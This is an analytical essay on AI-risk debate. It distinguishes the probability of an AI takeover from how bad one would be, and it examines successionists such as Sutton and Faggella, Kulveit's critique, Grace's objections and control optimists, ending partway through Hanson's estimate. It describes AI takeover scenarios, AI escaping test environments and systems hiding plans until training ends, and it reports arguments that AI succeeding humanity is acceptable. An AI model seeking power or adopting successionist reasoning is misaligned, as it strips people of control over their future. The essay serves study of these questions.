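# How "AI takeover is unlikely" gets confused with "AI takeover would not be bad"

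## What are the two claims, and how do they combine into an estimate of harm?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems come to hold most of the decisive power in the world, over armies, infrastructure, money and law, either against humanity's considered wishes or without humanity having thought the matter through. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, disagree about how much to worry. The optimists, who worry less, give two kinds of reasons. Some expect that a takeover will not happen, because AI systems will stay controllable or because institutions will hold them in check. Others think a takeover might well happen but would not be a disaster, perhaps because AI systems would run things decently or because their lives would matter as much as human lives do.

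The likelihood claim is that an AI takeover will probably not happen, and the badness claim is that it would be a catastrophe if it did. An optimist can be calm about takeover because they accept the likelihood claim, deny the badness claim, or both.

These claims need different evidence. The philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) that assessing how likely a takeover is means answering empirical questions about future technology and its setting, which philosophers are often poorly placed to answer. How bad a takeover would be also depends partly on facts, such as what AI systems would want and whether they would be conscious, but it depends too on what makes a future worth having, which experiments can't settle. Proof that engineers can always switch an AI system off would greatly lower the estimated likelihood of a takeover, but it wouldn't change how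 bad one would be.

One well-known argument for worry, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), ends with two separate premises. The first is that AI systems seeking power will permanently disempower all of humanity. The second is that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that destroys most of the value the future could have held. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates them when it maps the argument onto its own list of claims. A reader can accept the premise about disempowerment and doubt the one about catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves some room for that, since he does not assume that it is always good for humans to keep power. He is concerned about disempowerment by systems that people have lost control of.

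*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power. It points out that in a leading theorem in this area, "power" means the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent could want out of a selfless desire to benefit humanity. So even if the theorem applied to real systems, it would support a high probability of power-seeking without showing that the result would be bad.

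### What a takeover does to people

An AI takeover might not kill anyone. For example, AI systems running a country's armed forces, power grid and banks could stop accepting human orders and spread their control to other countries, while keeping the hospitals open and the shops full.

Extinction is the death of every human being, as when an AI system releases a pathogen that no one survives. It is a much more extreme outcome than disaster or even defeat. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that it needs its own analysis because human populations are dispersed and live in different circumstances, and some could adapt after very severe disruption. Anyone who argues that AI would cause extinction has to explain why no one would survive despite this. They add that evidence for one step in a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path.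 Extinction also does not require a takeover, because a human group could use an obedient AI system to build a weapon that kills everyone.

Disempowerment is the permanent loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not people die. People might live comfortably on pensions but no longer be able to change what the world's factories make by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment among their extreme endpoints and accept that people may survive and prosper materially under it. But not every loss of power is so grave. Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* interprets many of the senses at issue as ones that could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

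Gradual replacement can lead to the same outcome without a revolt. Firms, ministries and publishers each swap staff for cheaper AI over some decades, until hardly any institution depends on human work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states currently serve people fairly well partly because they need them. Labour receives around 60% of gross domestic product in the United States, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it, so companies have to please people who have wages to spend. If AI does the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens. Employers that resist lose ground to competitors that use AI. Bales uses "takeover" for cases in which AI systems seize power, which they need not do here. Gradual replacement still fits the wider definition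 above, because power passes to AI without humanity having considered the question and agreed.

"Displacement" covers extinction, disempowerment and gradual replacement. The word is convenient for describing a debate in which people often don't say which of these they mean, but it is too vague to use in an estimate.

### From two claims to one number

A common way to handle an uncertain loss is to multiply its probability by its size. For takeover this gives

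expected harm = p × D

where p is the probability that a takeover happens and D is the harm if it does, compared with a world in which people stay in charge. The likelihood claim is a claim about p, and the badness claim is a claim about D.

D has two parts, because a takeover would affect people now alive and also everything that comes after them. Let V be the value of the lives of people now alive if no takeover comes, and let F be the value of the long-term future under human direction. A world without a takeover is then worth V + F. In a world with one, people now alive lose some amount H, which leaves them with V − H. The long-term future still exists, but AI runs it, and it is worth some fraction r of what the human-run future would have been worth, which makes rF. Subtracting the second world from the first gives

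D = (V + F) − (V − H + rF) = H + (1 − r)F.

V cancels out, leaving the harm to the living, H, plus the part of the future's value that disappears when AI runs it, (1 − r)F.

If an asteroid kills everyone and nothing else takes humanity's place, r is 0 and all of F is lost. But AI systems that replaced humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation, as the AI researcher and essayist Matthew Barnett stresses (Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*), so we can't simply assume that r is 0 after an AI takeover. If r is 1, the AI-run future is worth exactly as much as the human one, and the second part of D is zero. The indifference premise is the assumption, stated or not, that r is about 1. Barnett comes close to stating it in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he calls privileging "human values" over "AI values" largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view.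 If r is above 1, the AI-run future is better than the human one, and D can be negative, which means the takeover counts as a gain. If r is below 0, the AI-run future is worse than an empty universe, for instance because it contains a great deal of suffering. All of this assumes that F is positive, so someone who expects the human-run future to be bad on balance needs a different calculation.

H varies just as widely with the kind of takeover. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats the takeover and what follows it as separate events. The paper argues that full automation of production or research would in fact require AI takeover, since management and political decisions are among the tasks to automate. It then starts a clock at the moment of takeover and gives humanity an extinction hazard, m(t), the instantaneous risk of dying out at time t. The probability that humanity survives until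 t is

M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds).

If the AI systems that take over understand human flourishing and care about it, the yearly risk of extinction may be zero, in which case humanity survives indefinitely. If the risk is a constant 1% a year, extinction is eventually certain, and humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is 100 years. The probability of takeover, p, can be the same in both cases.

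Kulveit and colleagues describe a case in which H is close to zero. In what they call relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth, but their share of economic influence shrinks and the economy turns towards projects that mean nothing to them. (In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot meet basic needs, so H is enormous.) Kulveit and colleagues argue that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss even if the quality of life never fell below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources to goals it chooses. Nearly all of that loss falls under (1 − r)F, so a reader who thinks r is close to 1 will see little harm in the same scenario.

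Takeovers could go very differently, so D is an average over the ways one might go, each weighted by its probability given that a takeover happens. Anyone who quotes a single D has made a judgement about those probabilities, usually without saying so.

### Whose lives count

Two families of ethical view disagree about which part of D matters, and the disagreement is large enough to swamp most disputes about p.

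Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it and whenever they live. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows what this view can require. A donor has $4,500. Giving it to a malaria charity saves a child who goes on to live another 70 good years. Giving it to a charity that works against nuclear war raises the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), and if humanity survives, the future will hold 10¹⁷ good lives of about 70 years each. The second gift adds ten lives in expectation, or 700 years against 70, so the total utilitarian chooses it. With the same figures in D, F is far larger than H, because there are more than twelve million future lives for each of the roughly eight billion present ones. An AI-run future worth 99% of the human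 one would still mean a loss equal to 10¹⁵ lives. If r is 1, there is no loss, and if r is higher, there is a gain, so a total utilitarian's D depends almost entirely on r. Because the view has no built-in preference for humans, Barnett argues that whether AI systems share human preferences does not matter much in itself to a total utilitarian, and that the value of making them share those preferences is very uncertain and plausibly near neutral.

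Person-affecting views start from the idea that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. Failing to create a happy person makes things worse for nobody. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whom Thornley quotes, held that it is good to make people happy, but that whether to bring more happy people into existence is a matter of indifference. These views differ on whose interests count. Presentists discount anyone not yet alive, while necessitarians count everybody whose existence does not depend on the choice at hand. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes a perspective based on the interests of existing people from an impersonal one that extends to all possible future generations. On the first perspective, F drops out of the sum and D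 shrinks to roughly H.

Takeover can still be harmful on a person-affecting view. If it kills everyone, H is the death of about eight billion people. But a bloodless takeover that left the living richer would count as almost no harm, whatever happened in later centuries. Many person-affecting theorists, however, are neutral about creating good lives but think it is bad to create miserable ones, so they would still count an AI-run future full of suffering as a harm. Thornley thinks person-affecting views lose most of their appeal under scrutiny, so nobody should treat the smaller D as the safe default.

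Barnett describes a further position, which he calls human species preservationism, that the continued existence of the human species matters over and above the welfare of any individual. He rejects it as speciesist. People who hold it would set r very low for any future without humans, however happy the AI systems were, but might set it much higher for a future in which humans survive as a protected minority. Much ordinary horror at extinction may rest on something like this view, although people seldom say so when they give a probability.

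### Four consistent positions

Because p and D are separate quantities, a person can hold any combination of views about them.

| | A takeover would be a catastrophe | A takeover would not be a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **A takeover is likely** | Expected harm is high; prevention is urgent | Expected harm is low or negative; people should prepare for a handover |
| **A takeover is unlikely** | Expected harm depends on how small p is and how large D is | Expected harm is very low; there is little to prevent |

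None of the four is contradictory. In particular, someone can consistently believe both that a takeover is unlikely and that it would not be bad, just as someone can think that a bridge will hold and that the drop beneath it is short. Each belief can have good grounds, but each needs its own argument, because showing that a takeover is unlikely does not show that it would not be bad.

In the lower left-hand cell, the expected harm can outweigh most other concerns even at a reassuring-sounding probability of 1%, if D is large enough. Many people who worry about AI think a takeover is improbable.

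Suppose two optimists each estimate an expected harm of 1, in arbitrary units. Optimist A puts p at 1% and D at 100. Optimist B puts p at 10% and D at 10. A safety measure that halved the probability of takeover would reduce expected harm by 0.5 on either estimate, so as long as nothing changes, the two will vote alike on how much to spend on it.

Suppose new evidence, perhaps a run of incidents in which AI systems escape human control, then persuades both of them that p is 90%. A's estimate rises from 1 to 90, and B's rises from 1 to 9. A should now treat prevention as an emergency, while B, who thinks a takeover is nearly certain, still expects less harm than A would have expected at a probability of 10%. No evidence about p could raise B's estimate above 10, which is B's value for D, because p can't exceed 100%.

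The formula also shows how B might have reached a D of 10. Suppose H is 10 and F is 90. A sets r at 0, so A's D is 10 + 90 = 100. B may have set r at 1, which leaves only the harm to the living, or B may hold a person-affecting view and never have counted F. Now suppose both optimists learn that an AI-run civilisation would be unconscious. A had already assumed this, so A's expected harm stays at 1. If B relied on the indifference premise, r falls to 0, D rises to 100, and B's expected harm rises to 10, ten times A's. If B holds a person-affecting view, B's estimate does not change.

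## How does an argument move from one claim to the other?

Optimists A and B reached the same estimate for different reasons, and a similar difference can be hard to see in ordinary arguments about AI. To reassure an audience, a speaker only has to make the expected harm look small, and a reason to lower p does that as well as a reason to lower D. The speaker can therefore switch from one kind of reason to the other, even within a sentence, and listeners may not notice because both make the expected harm look smaller.

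### Falling back

Someone may argue that an AI takeover won't happen and add that it would be fine if it did. Adding this fallback is not a mistake in itself. A tenant can argue that a window was already broken when he moved in and that, even if it wasn't, the lease makes the landlord pay for repairs, and either argument would be enough to show that he doesn't owe anything.

Fallback arguments about AI rarely settle the question completely, because most only lower p, the probability of a takeover, or D, the harm it would do. Suppose a listener starts with p at 20% and D at 100, for an expected harm of 20. An argument that lowers p to 5% reduces the expected harm to 5, and a further argument that halves D reduces it to 2.5. If the speaker says which argument lowers p and which lowers D, a listener who accepts only the first can settle on an expected harm of 5.

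When speakers don't say which claim they are defending, they can use an argument for one to avoid objections to the other. For example, a critic describes an AI agent breaking out of its test environment, and an optimist answers that a civilisation of AI systems might be as valuable as ours. The critic asks why it would be valuable, and the optimist answers that all this is decades away. Both replies sound relevant, but the optimist has answered neither objection.

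Even a labelled fallback can go wrong if both halves rest on the same reason. An optimist might think that AI systems will probably turn out decent, and conclude both that they won't seize power and that they would treat people well if they did. But a takeover would itself be evidence about whether they had turned out decent. Suppose the optimist is 90% sure that they will, and thinks that decent systems would take over 1% of the time and other systems 50% of the time. The probability of a takeover is then

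0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059,

or about 6%. Decent systems contribute only 0.009 of this, so if a takeover does happen, the probability that the systems behind it are decent is 0.009/0.059, or about 15%. The optimist can't carry the original 90% over to the second half of the argument. (The answer would be different if people tended to hand power willingly to decent systems, because takeovers by decent systems would then be more common.)

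### Changing what "doom" means

People who follow AI often ask each other for their "P(doom)", the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe. "Doom" has no agreed definition, so it can mean the loss of human control at the start of a conversation and extinction by the end.

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) catalogues arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It classifies one of them as optimistic about existential risk: powerful AI would still depend on human infrastructure, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some humans would survive. This is a reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction, but it should not reassure anyone worried about the collapse of civilisation, because it allows that civilisation might collapse.

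A change of meaning can also make people count the same optimism twice. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a takeover has a 20% chance of happening and that half of all takeovers would be catastrophic. If "doom" means a catastrophic takeover, the forecaster's P(doom) is 10%. A listener who takes "doom" to mean any takeover, and then hears the forecaster say that half of takeovers would be fine, may halve the 10% again and arrive at 5%. (Pessimists can make the reverse mistake, by quoting a probability that AI will take control as if it were the probability that everyone will die.)

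### From a good successor to the likely one

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to succeed humanity. It's easy to imagine a successor that would deserve to succeed us, such as a civilisation of wise, kind and happy AI systems to which humanity handed the world after centuries of thought, but it's much harder to show that the AI systems companies are on course to build would deserve to.

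In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) accuses successionists of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a claim that is hard to defend and retreating to an easier one when challenged. The easier claim, the motte, is that "some form of succession in future may happen and even be desirable". The harder claim, the bailey, is that "forms of succession likely to happen if we don't prevent them are good".

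The two claims have very different effects on D. The easy one only requires that some possible takeover would have an r of 1 or more, but D averages over the takeovers that might actually happen. If 5% of them would produce a civilisation as valuable as a human one and the other 95% would produce something worthless, the easy claim would be true, but the average r would be 0.05, and a takeover would on average destroy 95% of F.

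Daniel Faggella, one of the successionists Kulveit quotes, writes of a mind "above man as man is above rodents". This describes a successor by its merits. A reader could agree that such a mind would matter enormously and still doubt that anyone will build one soon, or that a system that capable would use its abilities well.

Kulveit says that successionist arguments "often" take the motte-and-bailey form, but he doesn't show any one person defending both claims, so readers have to check each case. The charge doesn't fit Barnett, for example, who argues directly about the value of unaligned AI systems and so openly defends something close to the hard claim.

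Kulveit suggests answering successionists by saying that a wiser future humanity might choose some kind of handover, but that people are nowhere near ready to make that choice. One commenter replied that this concedes too much, because successionists could say they only ever meant that AI would probably take over one day and that people should prepare for it. The commenter added that "maybe some future version of humanity will want" can be said of anything, because it's hard to prove much about people in the far future.

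### Using evidence for the wrong claim

Four podcast guests in the catalogue argued that any AI clever enough to wipe out the world would be clever enough to think about ethics and what people value. They offered this as a reason to think catastrophe unlikely. But a system that reasoned well about ethics might still take power, perhaps because it judged that it would govern better than people do. If the argument works, it mainly shows that a takeover would be less bad. (It may not work, since a system could understand ethics perfectly well without caring about it.)

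Five guests argued that AI systems have no drive to dominate, because humans got theirs from natural selection and AI systems didn't evolve that way. This is a reason to think a takeover is less likely, but it doesn't show that one would be harmless. It might even suggest the opposite, because AI systems that lack the drives evolution gave us may also lack the feelings that came with them, and an AI-run civilisation without feelings might be worth very little.

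Arguments from inevitability contain the same mistake in reverse. Kulveit quotes an essay by Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who write that the only real choice is whether to hasten a technological revolution or wait for others to start it. Kulveit places this among the narratives that make human obsolescence look like destiny. If a takeover were inevitable, p would be 1 and prevention would be wasted effort. But that would imply nothing about D, just as people can be certain they will die and still think death is bad.

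### A list that mixes the two

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) shows how easily the two kinds of reason can appear together. Katja Grace, who writes for the AI Impacts project, first sets out the usual case for worry in three steps: superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad by human standards as an empty universe, and systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future. She then lists sixteen objections, grouped by the step they attack, with the last aimed at the whole argument. The table sorts them by what each would lower if it were right.

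| Step under attack | Objections that would lower p | Objections that would lower D |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will pursue goals | Economic pressure may favour only mild forms of goal-pursuit; the pressure towards dangerous forms may be too weak | None |
| Their goals will be bad | Their goals may be short-term | Small differences in values may not be catastrophic; AI values may be close to human ones; value may not be fragile |
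| They would overpower humanity | Human power comes from shared knowledge more than individual intelligence; people with AI tools may keep up; people may not trust AI systems; many tasks leave little room for improvement; other advantages may outweigh intelligence; taking over may rarely be worth the cost; the amount of AI labour may be small; AI may improve slowly | None |
| The whole argument | People keep corporations roughly under control | Many people are broadly in favour of corporations, although corporate goals differ from human ones |

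Eleven of the sixteen would lower p, and three would lower D. The comparison with corporations appears in both columns. The table leaves out a complaint that terms such as "control" and "power" are vague, which could apply to either p or D. Grace's headings don't separate the two kinds, and her second group, on whether AI goals will be bad, contains both.

One objection in that group is "Maybe value isn't fragile". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, had argued that an AI could ruin the future if its values lacked a single component of human values. For example, an AI that knew everything people want except that they dislike boredom might repeat the same perfect moment forever. Grace replies that a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but an image model trained on many faces almost never does. An AI that learns human values from a lot of data might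 likewise get them slightly wrong without leaving anything out, and the future it created could be close to the best possible one. Someone can make this objection while accepting that AI will run the future.

The next objection, "Short-term goals", is about whether AI systems would try to take over, not how good the result would be. Someone who cares only about winning their current chess game has no reason to build up resources for later games. Similarly, AI systems with only short-term goals would have no reason to take over the universe, however strange or unpleasant those goals were. But if some of them developed long-term goals, the objection would give no reason to expect a good outcome.

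For each objection, Grace sketches what the world might look like if it were right. In her sketch for small differences in values, many superintelligent systems are at work, and the world isn't obviously moving in a worse direction "than when humans were in charge". So people are no longer in charge, and things are going fine. In her sketch for weak goal-pursuit, most demand is for systems like the text and image generators of the time, which transform inputs without trying to bring anything about. AI companies have since sold agents that pursue a task over many steps, which weakens that objection but has no bearing on whether value is fragile.

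The comparison with corporations is harder to classify because it bears on both claims. Grace rewrites the case for worry with "corporation" in place of "AI system" and points out that we don't think corporations will end the world. The comparison is reassuring because corporations' goals overlap enough with ours that many people are glad they exist, and because people and institutions can mostly contain the trouble they cause. If AI systems' goals overlapped with ours to the same degree but people couldn't contain the systems, a takeover would be likely but perhaps tolerable. If people could contain AI systems whose goals lacked that overlap, they would keep control of something dangerous.

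Grace made no mistake here, because she was looking for gaps in an argument that ends with "the future will very likely be bad", and an objection to any step makes a gap. She calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. But it would be a mistake to cite the sixteen objections as sixteen reasons to think a takeover unlikely, because at least three of them aren't reasons to think that.

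### Why either answer is a relief

Most of Kulveit's essay is about why successionist ideas spread, whether or not they are true. He starts with the discomfort of people who build AI. Most of them know the basic arguments for AI risk and are speeding the technology up anyway, yet almost everyone wants to see themselves as good. He adds that people are sad to think AI will make human skill and creativity obsolete, dread a future with nothing of value in it, and want to be on the winning side of history. Centuries of experience have also taught them that technology makes life better, which is hard to square with a warning that this technology might end it.

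This kind of discomfort is called cognitive dissonance. Kulveit compares cultural change to a search in which people recombine and alter existing ideas, and those that relieve a widespread tension tend to spread. For AI builders, an idea effective at relieving it would be that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good.

Kulveit describes several kinds of ideas that successionists can draw on. Some make humanity seem not worth saving, such as guilt about the environment. Others raise the standing of AI, such as the claim that favouring humans is a form of bigotry. Others make succession seem inevitable, or celebrate the strong replacing the weak. His example of the last kind is the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which paraphrases the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. Kulveit adds that AI systems can now spread such ideas,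 since chatbot personas that claim to be conscious may win attention and resources from their users.

Kulveit notes that people can relieve the same tension in more common ways, such as believing that it's better if the good guys build advanced AI first, or that "the risk is not that high". The second belief is a version of the likelihood claim, while successionism denies the badness claim. If he is right, either view would relieve the tension for someone building AI. That person therefore has little reason to notice which of the two they are relying on, and can switch to one when the other starts to seem doubtful.

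The essay offers quotations and a mechanism, but no measurements of how much dissonance AI builders feel or how many of them turn to successionism because of it. One commenter doubted this psychological explanation, arguing that most successionists never take the downsides seriously because they assume that progress is good, so they have no fear or sadness to relieve.

Another commenter agreed that such forces are powerful, but objected that one could write a very similar essay about "AI safety". This seems right, since the belief that the world is in danger and that you are among the few trying to save it is also flattering and gives its holders a heroic part to play. The commenter called it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and wanted three separate pieces, one on how systems of ideas spread in general, one arguing against successionism, and one applying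 the general account to successionism. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about the ideas of the "doom" camp, and had notes for an essay on them. He accepted that he could have used several examples, but said that readers tend to be confused by a general account without a case study.

Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. A successionist who finds the view comforting may still be right, and so may a frightened pessimist. Kulveit knows this and gives some direct counterarguments in an appendix, for example that most people want their children to inherit the future and that replacing humanity could destroy things we don't yet understand. Those arguments have to be judged separately from the psychology, which can give people a reason to check a belief more carefully when it makes them feel better.

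### Looking for the shift in real conversations

Truong and colleagues tried to find out where optimists and pessimists about AI disagree. They used 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, covering nearly every episode up to April 2025. Two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, independently broke each speaker's remarks into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared the results and produced a final version. The models sorted premises into five types: claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and moral judgements. They also filled in steps that speakers left out, assuming the speakers were trying to be coherent. This gave 1,130 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, which the models labelled optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

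There were 26 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 43 pessimistic ones. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one made 1,118 pairs, and 1,072 of them contained a real disagreement. For each of those, the models looked for the root, the earliest conflict that didn't depend on any other. For example, the root of the disagreement between the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy was that LeCun thinks people can control AI through its design and Yampolskiy thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible.

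Claims about causes were the root of about 37% of disagreements, and forecasts of about 27%. Moral judgements were the root of only 1.2%, although they made up about 15% of the premises. Truong and colleagues conclude that the two sides don't differ much on moral values. In this report's terms, almost everyone on the podcast seems to be arguing about p.

That may well be true of extinction, which nearly everyone thinks is bad. But the method would have trouble detecting someone who rejected the badness claim without saying so. Speakers left more than 90% of moral premises unstated, so the models had to supply them. In Yampolskiy's case they supplied "Humanity being destroyed is bad" with a confidence of 100. That was surely fair to Yampolskiy, but a model that supplied the same premise for a speaker who privately rejected it would hide the disagreement. The label "optimistic" doesn't reveal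 the disagreement either, because it covers both people who think a takeover is unlikely and people who think it would be fine.

In a later, larger version of the analysis, with 7,477 pairs on existential risk, moral disagreements were still about 5 percentage points less common as roots than the share of moral premises would predict. But they were about as common as expected among all disagreements, including those that followed from earlier ones. So people on the podcast do disagree about values, usually as a result of disagreeing about something else first. A conversation would show roughly the same pattern if it began with whether AI will take control and drifted into whether that would matter.

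### Three questions that expose the shift

Anyone who makes or hears a reassuring argument about AI can ask three questions about it.

People who disagree about whether an AI takeover would be a disaster can still compare their probabilities for it if the event is described without value words. "Doom", "catastrophe" and "flourishing" already imply that the outcome is bad or good. A neutral description might be that by 2100 AI systems control most of the world's armies, infrastructure and money, and that no human institution could take that control back.

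The question "If it happened, would you call it bad?" has to be about the same takeover that the person called unlikely, and they have to imagine it happening in the way it most likely would. If they thought it unlikely because they expected AI systems to be decent, a takeover would make that reason less believable.

People can test whether their conclusion depends on either claim by supposing that claim is false. Someone who argues that AI takeover is unlikely should imagine being shown that it is almost certain, and someone who argues that it would not be bad should imagine being persuaded that it would be terrible. If the conclusion still holds in both cases, the person has a genuine fallback. If it fails in either case, they need to defend the claim it depended on.

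An engineer might say that the risk of AI takeover isn't that high, and that AI systems would be worthy heirs anyway. She puts the probability at 15%. She says that whether a takeover would be bad depends on whether the systems were conscious, which she thinks is about as likely as not. But she admits that she would quit her job if she thought the probability of takeover was 60%. So she stays mainly because she thinks a takeover is unlikely, and her remark about worthy heirs has very little effect on her decision. A colleague who would stay even if a takeover were certain is relying on the claim about worthy heirs, so evidence that AI systems are under control would not support his position.

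## Which optimists deny the likelihood, which deny the badness, and which deny both?

Several well-known optimists have said enough in public to show which claim they rely on. One way to tell is to ask how their probability of doom would change if "doom" covered every future in which AI systems displaced humanity, including peaceful ones. Some would give almost the same probability as before, while others would have to move from under 1% to near certainty, because they expect displacement and don't object to it.

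### People who expect humans to stay in control

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that a catastrophic AI takeover is only about 1% likely. Their main reason is how developers train AI. A neural network is a large set of numbers, and developers can read and change every one of them, whereas a parent can only influence a child's brain from outside. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the system's performance. Belrose and Pope argue that a system using some of its capacity for a secret plot would perform slightly worse than one using all of it for the task, so training would tend to remove the plotting. Researchers can also copy a system, test it thousands of times and undo their mistakes. Belrose and Pope add that if people can control one generation of AI, it can help them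 control the next.

Critics of this kind of argument reply that a system planning to behave well until training ends would score as highly as an honest one, so training would do little to remove the plan. How much of the system's capacity such a plan would use is an empirical question, and the 1% figure depends heavily on the answer.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more on institutions than on training. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They distinguish intelligence from power (the ability to change one's surroundings) and argue that people can keep deciding how much power AI gets. A company wouldn't let a system run its finances until the system had proved reliable at smaller jobs, and even then the company would keep audits, restricted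 permissions and emergency shut-offs. People would spend more and more of their work supervising AI.

LeCun has two arguments that AI takeover is unlikely. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, that he calls large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, today's kind of AI is unlikely to take over, but some other kind might. To prevent that, he has long argued that engineers should build AI systems that act only to satisfy objectives written into them, including guardrails that the systems can't override.

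None of these arguments depends on a takeover turning out well, but counting peaceful displacement as doom would affect them differently. Belrose and Pope argue that AI will do what its developers want. If employers want to replace their staff, controllable AI makes that easier, and the gradual replacement that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require AI systems to disobey anyone. The probability of displacement could therefore be far above 1% even if Belrose and Pope are right about control. LeCun's guardrails wouldn't prevent displacement either, because they restrain AI systems but not the firms that buy them. Narayanan and Kapoor's view should change least. If firms adopt AI slowly and people spend more of their time supervising it, people are more likely to keep power in the gradual scenarios too.

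### People who would accept a successor

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award in 2025, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that succession from humanity to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it without fearing it. A Wall Street Journal writer who interviewed him had previously divided AI leaders into optimists, who thought people could align AI with human interests, and "doomers", who wanted to stop before AI exterminated everyone. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the writer placed Sutton in a third group, who wondered why any of this was a big deal.

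An interviewer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity. His answer, as extracted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, begins, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Jacobin, 2024) had earlier quoted him as saying that biological extinction was "not the point", because the light of humanity, its understanding and its consciousness, "can go on without meat humans".

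These remarks leave p very high but lower D in two ways. If human DNA isn't sacred, the end of the species adds no loss beyond that of the people in it. If consciousness continues in machines, much of what made the human future valuable might continue too, so r, the value of the AI-run future as a fraction of the human one, could be high. Neither point reduces H, the harm to people now alive. Someone can deny that human DNA is sacred and still think that killing eight billion people who want to live is terrible. Sutton also claims only that consciousness *can* go on without us, not that it would after the takeover we are likely to get.

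Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his early work on deep learning, objected for roughly this reason. He told Jacobin that Sutton and Google co-founder Larry Page were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he thought the law should forbid it.

Faggella, who runs the market research firm Emerj, sets conditions for AI replacing humanity. He organised an invitation-only symposium on what he calls the "worthy successor", which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes as an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that AI could simply be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella called him brave for coming. Faggella wants a successor partly because he expects little from a future without one. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him as writing that "dumb apes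 forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth.

According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Faggella has described the successor in terms of greater capability and intelligence, but he doesn't think capability is enough. In his essays and talks he also asks for consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing and to create new kinds of experience and value. An AI system that conquered the world to run the same calculation forever would lack the second trait, and perhaps both. In *AI After Us* (2026), he and Robert Wright discussed the traits of a worthy successor and the succession scenarios people should avoid.

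So Faggella's D depends on how often a takeover would produce a worthy successor. Call that share of takeovers q. Suppose a worthy successor's future would be worth w times F, the value of the human-run future, and that every other takeover would lead to a worthless one. The average r is then qw, and

D = H + (1 − qw)F.

A takeover counts as a gain only if qw is greater than 1 + H/F. When F is much larger than H, q has to be greater than about 1/w. If a worthy successor's future were worth twice the human one, more than half of takeovers would need to go well. If it were worth a hundred times as much, slightly more than 1% would be enough, so this kind of successionist would accept about 99 worthless outcomes for each good one. Faggella's conditions therefore give less protection the more highly he values the successor. He can answer that people could raise q by working out how to build a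 worthy successor before building any successor.

If "doom" meant any displacement of humans, Sutton's probability of doom would be close to 1. Faggella's would be too if he thinks a worthy successor will eventually arrive, although he would call only some displacements bad.

### What Hanson's "under 1%" leaves out

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is often quoted as one of the most confident optimists about AI. In a 2024 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Hanson put his P(doom) below 1%, while Shapira put his at around 50%.

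Hanson reached his low figure by listing what would have to happen. A weak AI system would have to improve itself enormously in a short time, and across many kinds of ability. It would have to have goals and act on them, stop serving its creators, and develop different values from theirs. People would have to fail to notice and stop it, and no other AI system could notice and oppose it. If each of these seven conditions had a 50% chance and they were independent, the probability of all seven would be 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%.

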